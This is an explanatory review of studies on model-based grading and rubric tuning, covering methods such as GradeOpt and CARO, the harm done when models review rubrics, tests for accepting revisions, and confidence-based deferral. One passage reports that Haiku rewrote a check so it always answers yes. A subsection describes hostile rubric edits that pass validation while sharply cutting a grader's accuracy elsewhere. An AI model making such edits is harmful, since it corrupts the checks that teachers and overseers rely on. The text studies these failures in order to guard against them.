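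In each round, the grader marks a batch of 64 answers. Half are chosen at random, and half resemble answers that the grader confidently marked wrong­ly. The reflector then works on random groups of eight errors, and each group leads to a different candidate list of rules. The program keeps the four lists that give the best agreement with the human marks on the validation answers, and the next round starts from those.

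One question asked teachers what a pupil understood about the heights of objects and the lengths of their shadows. A teacher replied that the proportions were equal because the time and the angle of the sun were the same. The experts gave this reply 2 points, but the grader gave it 1 because it cited nothing from the pupil's work. The reflector's output acknowledged that this evidence was missing but still justified the 2. The refiner then added a rule that gives 2 points to any reply that mentions equal proportions and conditions like these, even without evidence from the pupil's work.

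This example shows a weakness of the approach, which treats every human mark as correct. If the experts were too generous to this teacher, the new rule inflates the marks of everyone who gives a similar reply.

Chu and colleagues tested GradeOpt on two collections. One has teachers' replies to eight questions about teaching mathematics, with 229 to 265 replies per question and scores from 0 to 2. The other has 252 high school physics answers, which people marked on 11 yes-or-no criteria. For each question or criterion, they used 70% of the answers for tuning, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The table compares GradeOpt with APO, a general method for improving prompts, and gives averages across the questions.

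| Rubric | Teachers, accuracy | Teachers, Cohen's kappa | Physics, accuracy | Physics, Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric | 67% | 0.43 | 83% | 0.52 |
| Tuned with APO | 80% | 0.63 | 90% | 0.62 |
| Tuned with GradeOpt | 83% | 0.68 | 92% | 0.66 |

Any tuning method gives most of the benefit. Each test had only about 50 answers, so GradeOpt's average lead over APO is at most one or two answers per question. The validation sets had only around 25 answers, so the choice between two similar rule lists is partly luck.

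### Putting questions to an expert

Graded examples may not show what a technical term in the rubric means, or how to grade an answer unlike any in the calibration set. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a human expert to GradeOpt's loop. In this version, GradeHITL, a model reads the rubric and some graded answers and writes questions about what is unclear. For the algebra rubric, it might ask whether a student who finds x = 3 by trying numbers has used a valid method.

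An expert could not answer every question, so the program ranks them by how uncertain the grader was about the answers that prompted them. The expert answers the top-ranked questions, and a model answers the rest. The program adds each question and its reply to the grading prompt, and keeps the pair only if the grader then gives the right score. A selector trained by reinforcement learning chooses two of these pairs to give the reflector along with the grader's errors.

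Li and colleagues used 1,376 teachers' replies to six questions about teaching mathematics, with 80% for tuning and 20% for testing. One expert took part, and GPT-4o filled all the model roles. These are the averages over the six questions:

| Method | Accuracy | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric | 62% | 0.56 |
| GradeOpt | 80% | 0.74 |
| GradeHITL, random pairs | 80% | 0.72 |
| GradeHITL, trained selector | 82% | 0.77 |

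Random pairs of questions and replies were no better than none, so the small improvement depends on the selector. The gain is about one more correct mark per question, in tests of about 46 replies each. The study has no version in which a model answers all the questions, so it can't show how much the expert contributed.

### Rewriting essay rubrics

*Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler loop, in which the same model grades the essays and revises the rubric. In each of ten rounds, the model scores ten essays from a set of 100, compares its scores and rationales with the human scores, and writes a complete new rubric instead of adding rules to the old one. The program keeps the new rubric only if it raises QWK on a separate set of 100 validation essays.

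The tests covered five models, all since superseded: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Next-80B. The models graded 179 essays from the ASAP collection, scored from 1 to 6, and 1,100 essays by learners of English from the TOEFL11 collection, graded at three levels. The tuned rubric produced better agreement than the human rubric for four of the five models on ASAP but for only two on TOEFL11. The largest gains in QWK were 0.47 on ASAP and 0.19 on TOEFL11.

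Harada and colleagues also tried three starting points: the full human rubric, a simplified version, and a single sentence asking for a score on the scale. This table shows QWK before and after tuning:

| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human rubric | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified rubric | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
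| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The single sentence gave the best result on both collections. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tuned the instructions a model uses to write its rubrics. Starting from a one-sentence instruction led to an average QWK of 0.62 across the ten short-answer questions after tuning, compared with 0.60 for a paragraph and 0.57 for a detailed five-step procedure. The experts' rubrics averaged 0.55. Starting with more detail may limit the model's search for rules that work well for it, though differences this small could also be due to chance. Either way, a teacher with plenty of marked answers may not need to write a long rubric first.

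The revised essay rubrics contain many explicit rules of the form "if the essay does this, give that score", with key points in bold and a summary table at the end. Even with these rubrics, the best QWK on ASAP in the results table is 0.48, well below the usual minimum of 0.70.

### Repairing one kind of error at a time

All these loops show the model a mixture of errors. Suppose several answers deserve 3 points, but the algebra grader gives some of them 1 point and others 4. A model that has to fix both errors at once might write "give credit for partial understanding, but do not overlook slips", which settles neither case, or it might write two rules that contradict each other. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, call this problem "rule dilution" and argue that it limits methods such as GradeOpt, which several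 of them had helped to develop.

Their alternative, CARO, sorts the errors with a confusion matrix. This is a table with a row for each human score and a column for each score from the grader, so every cell off the diagonal counts one kind of mistake. The loop then changes as follows:

1. The program picks up to four cells with the most errors.
2. For each cell, the reflector reads only the errors in that cell. It also sees some borderline answers that the grader marked correctly and a summary of the whole matrix.
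3. The refiner writes a rule for that cell. It knows which other cells are under repair, so that it can avoid a rule that makes those errors worse.
4. A model also merges the separate rules into one list, which puts the commonest error first and says which rule wins in a conflict.
5. The separate rules and the merged list compete as additions to the current rubric. The program keeps four versions and favours a mixture of targets.

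One science question asked young pupils how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full answer has four steps: light reaches the pigeon, reflects off it, enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two correct steps deserves 2 points, and an answer with none deserves at most 1. With the original rubric, the grader gave 1 point to 24 answers that deserved 2, and these mistakes made up 53% of its errors.

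CARO added a rule that a single correct step is enough for 2 points. The errors it targeted fell from 24 to 4, but the grader then gave 2 points to nine answers that deserved 1. A second rule required an identifiable step in the path of the light, not just a vague remark about seeing. This reduced those nine errors to five without bringing back the earlier ones. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.49 after the first rule and to 0.55 after the second.

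Chu and colleagues tested CARO on the 252 physics answers, on eight tasks for mathematics teachers and on five elementary science tasks. They used GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, in every role, split the data as in the GradeOpt study and averaged three runs. The table shows Cohen's kappa.

| Data | Answers per task | Experts' rubric | GradeOpt | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 252 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
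| Mathematics teachers | 224–236 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Elementary science | 199–434 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

CARO did better than GradeOpt on every collection, but the accuracy figures exaggerate its lead in physics. Average accuracy in physics was 75% with GradeOpt and 90% with CARO, and about 40% of that difference came from one of the 11 criteria. Almost all the answers had the same human mark on that criterion. Accuracy on it rose from 27% to 90%, but kappa was −0.02, meaning agreement with the human marks was no better than chance.

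Using a stronger model may improve grading as much as tuning the rubric. In the GradeOpt study, GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.52 on the physics answers with the experts' untuned rubric. GPT-4o mini reached 0.55 only with CARO. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have tested on different answers from the collection, but it suggests trying a stronger grader before collecting hundreds of marks to tune a weaker one.

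### Do mixed errors produce conflicting rules?

The main evidence for rule dilution is an ablation, a test of how much one part of a system matters. Chu and colleagues checked whether the best final rubric in each run came from a rule for a single cell or from the merged list. It came from a single-cell rule in 67 of 72 runs (93%).

This is less lopsided than it sounds, because the candidates include more single-cell rules than merged lists. For each merged list, there are up to two single-cell rules on a yes-or-no criterion, which allows two kinds of error, and up to four on the other tasks. A random choice would therefore pick a single-cell rule at most about 74% of the time. The preference for single-cell rules is still clear, and it supports adding short, specific rules over rewriting everything at once.

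But the ablation doesn't quite test the objection. The merged list also comes from separate diagnoses of each kind of error, so the result shows that merging rules hurts, not that mixing errors does. A winning rubric can also contain rules for several kinds of error, because each round builds on the rules from earlier rounds. A direct test would run CARO with all the errors in one group and everything else unchanged, but the paper reports no such run. The comparison with GradeOpt can't replace that test, because CARO also adds the borderline examples, the summary of the matrix and a different way of choosing candidates.

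Chu and colleagues also point to individual runs on one physics criterion, where GradeOpt's accuracy went up and down, falling from 55% to 51% in one run and from 63% to 59% in another. Its three runs ended between 59% and 71%, while CARO's climbed fairly steadily to between 80% and 82%. Conflicting rules would produce such swings, but so would chance, because the batches and test sets were small.

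The falcon question shows that separating the errors doesn't prevent interference either. The rule for one cell created errors in a neighbouring cell, even though CARO's prompts include an instruction to avoid this. Separation did make the side effect easy to see and repair in a later round, which may be its main advantage.

### The cost in human grades

Model calls cost little. Chu and colleagues estimate about 8,000 calls and $2 per task for CARO, and 40,000 calls and $5 for GradeOpt. Human marking costs more. This table counts the answers people had to mark before tuning could finish, excluding those for the final test. The row for Wang and colleagues is an estimate based on the number of rounds most of their runs took.

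| Study or method | Marked answers for tuning and validation, per rubric | Test answers |
|---|---|---|
| GradeOpt | 183–212 | 46–53 |
| GradeHITL | about 183 | about 46 |
| Reflect-and-Revise | 200 | 179 or 1,100 |
| CARO | 159–347 | 40–87 |
| Wang and colleagues | about 500–1,000 | about 260–360 |

These methods take more human work than these counts show. In the GradeOpt and GradeHITL studies, at least two people marked each answer and a third settled disagreements, so 183 marked answers took at least 366 human marks. GradeHITL also needs the expert's replies, plus marked answers to other questions to train its selector.

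A teacher with 200 students who marks 183 answers to tune a rubric has already graded most of the class by hand. Tuning on this scale makes sense for an exam company with thousands of scripts, or for a question reused every year. Grade-Like-a-Human is closer to classroom scale, with 40 answers per question in total, but its results have the weakest safeguards.

A smaller calibration set might be enough, but these studies give little guidance on how small it can be. Chu and colleagues propose gradually adding marked answers to GradeOpt until the improvement slows, but they report results for only one size, 100 extra answers.

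### New students, questions and models

Those 100 answers were part of a test with new respondents. Chu and colleagues collected about 1,350 new answers to each of two questions from teachers across the United States, and graded them with the rules GradeOpt had learned from the original answers. They set aside 100 answers per question for possible further tuning and tested on the rest.

| Rubric | Question 1, original test | Question 1, new teachers | Question 2, original test | Question 2, new teachers |
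|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric | 85% | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| Tuned with GradeOpt | 92% | 70% | 91% | 82% |
| Tuned again on 100 new replies | | 78% | | |

The tuned rubric still beat the original, but its advantage shrank from 7 to 3 percentage points on the first question and from 19 to 7 on the second. These tests are about 25 times as large as the original tests, so they give a much steadier estimate of the gain from tuning. Some of the original gain may have come from rules that fitted the first group of teachers too closely, like the one about the angle of the sun.

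GradeOpt also includes a check meant to detect such problems without new human marks. It compares the grader's average confidence on the new replies with its average confidence on the old ones. Confidence fell on the first question, where accuracy fell most, and rose on the second. Two questions are too few to establish that the check works.

A rubric for one question can't simply be reused for another, because its rules may apply only to that question's topic. Wang and colleagues therefore tuned general advice on how to write a rubric. GPT-5.4, since superseded, diagnosed the errors of Qwen3.5-9B and proposed rules that could not mention the question's topic, such as how to separate adjacent scores. On the question that supplied the marked answers, the tuned advice beat the starting advice in 27 of 30 cases, with a median relative gain in QWK of 31%. The benefit carried over only partly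 to other questions, because some of the rules suited only the original question despite the ban on naming its topic.

It is even less certain that a tuned rubric will suit another model. GradeOpt, GradeHITL, Reflect-and-Revise and CARO tested each tuned rubric only with the model it was tuned for. The rubrics may well transfer poorly, because many rules correct the tendencies of a particular grader. CARO's rule that one correct step earns 2 points helped a grader that was too harsh, but it could make a lenient grader worse. Ma and colleagues saw this kind of reversal on proofs. When they told the models to follow the rubric literally, o3's error increased and Gemini 2.5 Pro's decreased.

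Running the whole loop again for the new model is safer, but it doesn't always help. In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GradeOpt with Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.2% on five short-answer questions and from 12.5% to 10.5% on a set of essays, although QWK rose slightly on both. Their own method, which learns to predict which marks a rubric change will correct or make wrong, raised accuracy on the essays to 34.9%. So tuning could help even this weak grader, but the model still gave about two essays in three the wrong score.

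## How rubric revision can make grading worse

Most of the tuning methods in the last section keep a new rubric only if it agrees better with human marks. A teacher without marked answers might instead ask a model to review the rubric for gaps and ambiguities. This takes almost no effort, and the new rubric usually looks more thorough. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* and found that it can ruin a good rubric.

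The main test used security reports on 12 fictional cloud computing set-ups. Each set-up had an inventory with two planted problems, such as a folder of payroll files that anyone on the internet could open. A correct report described both problems. A flawed one left out a problem, invented one, placed one on the wrong account or exaggerated the danger. The grader compared the report with the inventory and answered a list of checks, and the report passed only if every answer was yes. Three recent Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did all the grading and rubric revision. Models also wrote the graded reports and summaries, so the size of the effects may differ for student work in a classroom.

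### What makes a grader strict

Asgari and colleagues first compared six handwritten checks per set-up with twelve that Opus generated from the inventory. Sonnet graded 72 reports, 24 of them correct, with the checks presented in three ways. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

| Rubric | Yes-or-no checks | One paragraph | Each check scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six handwritten checks | 96% | 98% | 96% |
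| Twelve generated checks | 4% | 4% | 8% |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report, so a test with only flawed reports would have shown no difference between them. Changing the grader model had little effect on the results. With yes-or-no checks, the three models passed 96% to 100% of correct reports under the handwritten rubric and 0% to 4% under the generated one.

Correct reports failed the generated checks because the checks required things the task did not. One check required the report to recommend closing public access to the payroll files, but the report only had to describe the problem.

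Across all the rubrics, Sonnet's pass rate for correct reports ranged from 2% with eight generated checks to 100% with no checks. But with no checks, Sonnet also passed every report that left out a planted problem.

The choice of model mattered more when the rubric was vague. In one version, a report passed only if it scored 5 out of 5 on general qualities such as completeness. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%. A teacher whose grader seems too harsh should therefore look for unnecessary checks before paying for a stronger model, unless the rubric is little more than a rating scale for general qualities.

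### How small false fails add up

Checks that are each rarely wrong can together reject a lot of correct work. Suppose a rubric has ten checks, each of which wrongly fails 5% of correct work, and a piece of work has to pass all ten. If the mistakes are independent, about 60% of correct work passes (0.95¹⁰), even though none of the checks would look faulty by itself. If the mistakes overlap, more work passes, up to 95% when all ten checks fail the same pieces.

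When a program adds up points instead, the same ten checks do less harm. With one point per check, correct work would still average 9.5 out of 10, although only 60% would get full marks.

Asgari and colleagues saw the same difference when they relaxed the rule for passing. With a shorter generated rubric, 5.6% of correct reports passed when every check had to be met, and 69.4% passed when one failure was allowed. Three rounds of rewording the checks had left the figure at 5.6%.

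The effect also appeared on RAGTruth, a public collection of model-written answers and news summaries that people had checked against their sources. The grader judged 160 of these, half of them faithful, with rubrics of different lengths:

| Rubric | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 81% | 88% |
| Three general checks | 78% | 93% |
| Six | 56% | 96% |
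| Ten | 41% | 95% |

The first three checks were worth having, but the other seven lowered the share of faithful responses that passed by 36 percentage points and caught almost no additional unfaithful ones. One question asked why Oracle has two chief executives. A faithful answer explained that the founder had stepped down and named the two people who now held the job. The grader failed it under a check against going beyond the source, although the explanation was the source's main point.

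On SummEdits, a collection of conversation summaries, ten checks lowered the pass rate for accurate summaries only from 91% to 77%. The general checks there rarely required anything that an accurate summary lacked.

### Finer rubrics on a thermodynamics exam

A study of 252 students' thermodynamics exams doesn't quite show that fine-grained rubrics can "paradoxically reduce" grading accuracy, although Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) cite it for that claim in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*.

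*Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) used GPT-4, now obsolete, to grade transcriptions of handwritten answers. The researchers graded the first problem in three ways, averaged ten runs and compared the totals with the teaching assistants' using R², the share of the variation in one set of marks that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.

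| What the model scored | Material supplied | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 22 rubric items | Detailed rubric | 0.58 |
| Five parts of the problem | Sample solution | 0.56 |
| The whole problem at once | Sample solution | 0.43 |

Agreement was highest with the most fine-grained rubric, but only slightly higher than with grading by parts. The main problem was that GPT-4 often skipped items or awarded more points than were available. The researchers had to repeat so many runs that they used this method on only one of the four problems. GPT-4's scores on individual items also agreed poorly with the assistants'.

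Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest keeping the detailed rubric but applying it to one part of the problem at a time, so that the model tracks only a few items at once. Detail may be less useful for essays, since Harada and colleagues cite earlier work in which more detailed rubrics did not always improve a model's scores. The number of checks is therefore a poor guide to whether a rubric is too strict, and a teacher learns more by trying each check on work that deserves to pass.

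### What happens when a model reviews the rubric

Asgari and colleagues then had models revise two good rubrics for four rounds without any graded examples. They prompted the models to look for ambiguities, gaps, checks that another grader might misread, and flaws that no check would catch.

The first rubric was the handwritten one. The second was the label-taught rubric, which began as a generated draft that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. Opus revised it once after seeing 36 reports together with their correct verdicts, and the pass rate rose to between 81% and 83%. The pass rate was 75% on the eight set-ups that none of those 36 reports came from.

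Opus had learned from the labels that recommendations were optional. The labels had also led it to add an open-ended check that the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. To test this check, the researchers added one new weakness to each inventory and graded a report that did not mention it. Opus had seen the new weaknesses for four of the set-ups when it learned from the labels, but the models that later reviewed the rubrics saw none of them, so those models could not have anticipated these 12 omissions.

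| Model and restriction | Handwritten rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, two separate attempts | 6% and 11% | 25% and 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, may only delete or merge checks | 100% | 100% |

The models made the handwritten rubric too strict, mostly by adding checks for recommendations. In the payroll example, the final version from Opus had three new requirements, and all three correct reports failed each one.

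The label-taught rubric had the opposite problem. Opus usually deleted the open-ended check, calling it vague. In the payroll example, it complained that the check hinted at nonexistent weaknesses, but the hint described the weakness the researchers had added to the inventory. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a list of expected items, so it no longer covered anything unexpected. Haiku sometimes wrote into the check that the inventory had no further weaknesses and that the answer should be yes.

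Reviews also made label-taught rubrics stricter on the two public collections. After two rounds, the pass rate fell from 78% to 59% for accurate summaries and from 71% to 48% for faithful RAGTruth responses, while the share of flawed work the rubrics caught rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Even deleting and merging checks lowered the pass rate for accurate summaries to 71%, because merging produced longer checks with more ways to fail.

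The prompts may explain part of the harm. The model was asked to find gaps and uncaught flaws, which encourages extra requirements, but was never asked to find checks that failed good work. It was also not told that recommendations were optional. A teacher who gives the model a full description of the task might get better revisions, but the study did not test this.

In another experiment, asking the model to write its own test cases did not help. The model wrote reports that it thought should pass or fail, and revised the draft rubric whenever the grader disagreed. The grader's verdicts matched the model's on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, yet the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had included recommendations in its own "correct" reports, so the tests could not show that requiring recommendations was wrong. Self-review of a single verdict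 has a similar weakness, because the model again has no outside evidence of what is right.

### Dividing a failure among the checks

To repair a rubric, a teacher needs to know which checks catch real flaws and which fail good work. Counting how many answers each check fails is misleading, because several checks may fail the same answer. Asgari and colleagues therefore divide each failure equally among the checks that caused it, so if an answer fails F checks, each of those checks gets a share of 1/F.

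This is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing the result of joint work among the participants. If we add the checks to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict changes to a fail when we add the first failed check. If three checks failed, each has a one in three chance of being first, so each gets a third.

Suppose a rubric for the algebra question has three checks, and an answer must meet all of them. An answer meets "Steps" if every line follows from the one before, and "Value" if it ends with x = 3. A model reviewing the rubric has added the third check, "Substitution", which an answer meets only if the student tested the solution in the original equation, although the question didn't require this.

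| Answer | Correct? | Failed checks | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slips cancel out and give x = 3 | No | Steps | 1 |
| A slip gives x = 3/5, which the student tests wrongly | No | Steps, Value | 1/2 |
| A slip gives x = 3/5, with no test | No | Steps, Value, Substitution | 1/3 |
| Correct work with no test | Yes | Substitution | 1 |
| Correct work with a test | Yes | None | 0 |

Shares from flawed answers count as credit, and shares from correct answers count as blame. Steps gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, in credit, Value gets 0.83, and Substitution gets 0.33. The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed answers caught. Substitution also gets all the blame, which is 1 point for the one correct answer that failed.

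Steps is the only check that fails the first answer, so deleting it would let that bad answer pass. The teacher should remove Substitution, because the other checks would still catch every bad answer the rubric catches now, and the fourth answer would rightly pass.

The Value check has no unique catch and no blame, so it looks unnecessary on these five answers. But another student might stop at 15 = 5x and never give a value, and only this check would fail that answer. The calculation can't show how useful a check is when none of the marked answers has the flaw it was meant to catch. It also has to be repeated after every deletion, because two checks that catch the same flaw will each look unnecessary until one of them is deleted.

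Applied to the security rubrics, the method showed that 78 of the 186 checks the models deleted during the reviews had a unique catch, and only 2 had any blame.

### Tests for accepting a revision

Asgari and colleagues propose treating a rubric revision like a change to a computer program, which has to pass tests before it replaces the old version. They compared four tests:

- **Comparison with labelled reports:** accept the whole revision only if it loses at most one correct pass and one catch on 36 labelled reports, and still catches every unanticipated omission among them.
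- **Freeze:** never delete or rewrite a check that came from a person or from labels, and block any new check that fails more than half of all reports for its set-up. This needs no labels at the time of revision.
- **Attribution:** block the deletion of a check with a unique catch, the addition of a check with any blame, and any rewrite that causes a false fail or loses a unique catch.
- **Attribution and freeze together.**

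They applied the tests to the ten series of revisions in which the models could do more than delete or merge, and measured the results on eight set-ups. The combined test kept nine of the ten rubrics within 5 percentage points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had rewritten the open-ended check so heavily that the program treated it as a new one. The pass rate for correct reports fell from 75% to 58%.

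Nine out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because the simple comparison with labelled reports also kept nine rubrics at their starting quality, by rejecting every revision to them. It failed on the tenth, where a revision changed no verdict on the labelled reports but cut the pass rate elsewhere from 96% to 71%. A teacher who ignored every revision would have kept all ten rubrics at their starting quality. The combined test also had an advantage, because it could use labels from the set-ups on which it was scored.

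Used alone, the parts of the combined test had clearer weaknesses. Attribution let the models delete the open-ended check, because only one report in each set-up showed the check's value, and the researchers hid that report's label while scoring it. The freeze let through new checks that failed only a minority of reports.

A test is more useful if it also lets improvements through, and RAGTruth provides some evidence that this can happen. In one series, attribution alone accepted changes that raised the pass rate for faithful responses from 71% to 86% and the catch rate from 89% to 93%. But the combined test, which froze every label-taught check, left both rates unchanged. On the conversation summaries, the combined test reduced the damage from the unrestricted reviews, but the pass rate still fell from 78% to 69%.

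Pu and colleagues use a stricter acceptance test in RubricWorld, counting corrected and newly wrong decisions separately at each boundary between scores, such as the line between 3 and 4 points. Suppose a change corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and makes 2 of 80 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, but that figure alone doesn't show the two new errors.

A change passes only if it corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoils at most 8% of the right decisions, with a margin for chance. Even at 95% confidence for each limit separately, this takes at least 14 wrong decisions, all corrected, and 36 right ones, all left intact. Each round also needs fresh marked answers, so that revisions don't gradually fit the rubric to the test. These requirements make the method hard to use in a single class.

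### Overfitting a small calibration set

Without fresh answers, tuning can overfit the rubric to quirks of the calibration set. Part of the problem is that the highest-scoring rubric may owe some of its score to luck. Suppose a teacher tests ten rubrics on 25 answers, and each rubric would be right 70% of the time in the long run. If their scores vary independently, the best one will score about 83% on average. With 200 answers, it will score about 75%. The inflation is smaller when the rubrics tend to get the same answers wrong, but the top score is still likely to be too high. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) warns of the same effect in a system that chose its best prompt on 24 tasks.

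Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of the gain from prompt tuning is lost on new examples. They tuned prompts for tasks such as legal classification and mathematics, using two older OpenAI models and usually about 25 validation examples. None of the tasks was grading, but the tuning loop was similar to rubric revision. In 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation examples and 5.2 on new ones.

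Small overall changes also hid many individual ones. On 49 legal questions, one tuned prompt corrected eight answers and made nine others wrong, a net loss of one, but 17 students with those answers would have received different marks. Accuracy reached 95.3% when the researchers deliberately let the tuning program see the test questions, compared with 73.4% when they hid them.

In one run reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a question-answering system improved by 15.6 percentage points on the examples used to choose the prompt but did 3.2 points worse than the original on new ones. The tuning loop therefore needs separate test answers.

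### Edits that pass validation and shift judgements elsewhere

Even a proper test set gives little protection if the rubric is later used on different material. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied graders that choose the better of two chatbot responses. They searched for rubric edits that kept accuracy on one collection of responses but reduced it on another. In the worst case, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an older model, rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the first collection. On the second, it fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, not much better than guessing.

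This drop of 27.9 percentage points came from a hostile editor, but ordinary tuning did much less damage. Ding and colleagues tested four pairs of collections. When they tuned the rubric only for accuracy on the first collection in each pair, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the second changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points.

The harmful edits were hard to spot by reading. In blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. One edit favoured shorter responses, which sounds reasonable but led the grader to prefer answers that left out useful information. Requiring the rubric to keep its accuracy on an additional collection reduced the damage in three of the four pairs, but in the worst case the whole 27.9-point drop remained. Before reusing a tuned rubric for a new question or group of students, a teacher would need to mark some of the new answers by hand.

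## Choosing which grades a person should check

A teacher who has time to mark only some answers by hand should choose the ones the model probably graded wrongly. One way to find them is deferral, in which the model gives each grade a confidence score, and a program accepts the grades that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Sun and colleagues' circuit-grading system sent 3% to 4% of solutions to a teaching assistant this way.

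Suppose a model grades the first student's correct algebra five times and invents the sign error once. Four runs give 4 points and one gives 3, so the grade of 4 has a confidence of 80%. This is below a threshold of 90%, so the teacher checks the answer. If every run made the same error, the wrong grade would have a confidence of 100% and the teacher would not check it.

### How much error a threshold leaves

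A stricter confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate among the automated grades, but it leaves more grades for people to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 grades are wrong, and the 200 least certain grades contain 60 of these errors. A random 200 would contain about 20, so a teacher would find about three times as many errors by checking the least certain grades.

If the teacher corrects all 60 errors, 40 remain, and 4% of all grades are wrong. If the teacher corrects only half of them, 70 remain, or 7%. The table extends the example with the assumption that the 500 least certain grades contain 84 of the errors.

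| Grades a person checks | Error rate among automated grades | Wrong overall, perfect review | Wrong overall, half of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| 500 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | | 0% | 5% |

When reviewers miss half of the errors they see, raising the number of checks from 200 to 500 removes only 12 more errors, and checking every grade still leaves 5% wrong. Checking more carefully would help more than checking more grades. Reviewers can also introduce errors. Of the first 200 grades they check, 140 were already right, and wrongly changing one in twenty of those would add seven errors.

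The grader was confident in the 40 wrong grades outside the first 200, so the teacher would normally never see them. The teacher can estimate how many such errors there are by marking a random sample of the accepted grades. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 100 would contain about five errors.

### When confidence matches accuracy

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the grader is right, so that 80% of the grades with a confidence of 80% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. To calculate it, a program sorts the grades by confidence into bands, typically ten, and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct grades. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of grades in its band.

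Suppose a grader gives 60 grades a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 of them right, or 80%. It gives another 40 grades a confidence of 0.75 and gets 28 right, or 70%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful for deferral. This grader is right on 76 of its 100 grades, so it would have a calibration error of 0 if it gave every grade a confidence of 0.76. But those scores wouldn't help the teacher choose which grades to check. Deferral also needs scores that rank right grades above wrong ones. A common measure of this, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right grade has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a grader that gives every grade a confidence of 0.76 and 0.57 for the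 grader with two levels of confidence.

### Three sources of confidence

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three ways of getting a confidence score:

- The model states its confidence from 1 to 10 along with its verdict, and a program converts the number to a scale from 0 to 1.
- The model grades the answer five times, and the score is the share of runs that give the majority verdict.
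- The program reads the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no" when it wrote its verdict. This is the token probability, a token being a word or part of a word.

In one study, seven open-weight models, all since superseded, judged whether each of 22,755 student responses met a rubric item, and they were right on about 74% of the responses. The responses came from three collections: long chemistry answers, short science answers and short answers about electronics.

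The first two columns of the table are averages over all seven models and all three collections. The last column shows the average share of the short science collection that the four larger models could grade automatically with an error rate of at most 10%.

| Signal | Calibration error | AUC | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.61 | 31% |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.229 | 0.56 | 0.4% |
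| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.61 | 20% |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error on every collection, for both smaller and larger models, and it needs only one run. Repeated grading did badly because all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts. Its average confidence was therefore about 97%, but only 74% of the verdicts were right. This overconfidence accounts for nearly all of its calibration error. No threshold can separate one unanimous verdict from another, so if more than 10% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, the system can't meet a 10% error limit.

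Calibration error alone exaggerates the advantage of stated confidence. A teacher who learns from a marked sample that unanimous verdicts are right 75% of the time can treat 100% agreement as 75% confidence. This removes most of the calibration error but doesn't change which answers the teacher should check first. Token probability had the worst calibration error but ranked the verdicts as well as stated confidence did. Stated confidence still allowed the most automation and costs almost nothing, so it is a sensible first choice.

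None of the signals was strong, since an AUC of 0.61 is not far above chance. The short science answers were also the easiest collection. On the chemistry answers, the larger models could automate only 4% of the verdicts within the same 10% limit, even using stated confidence. With a 5% limit, no model could automate more than 19.5% of the verdicts on any collection. More accurate models should allow more automation, but their confidence scores would need a new test.

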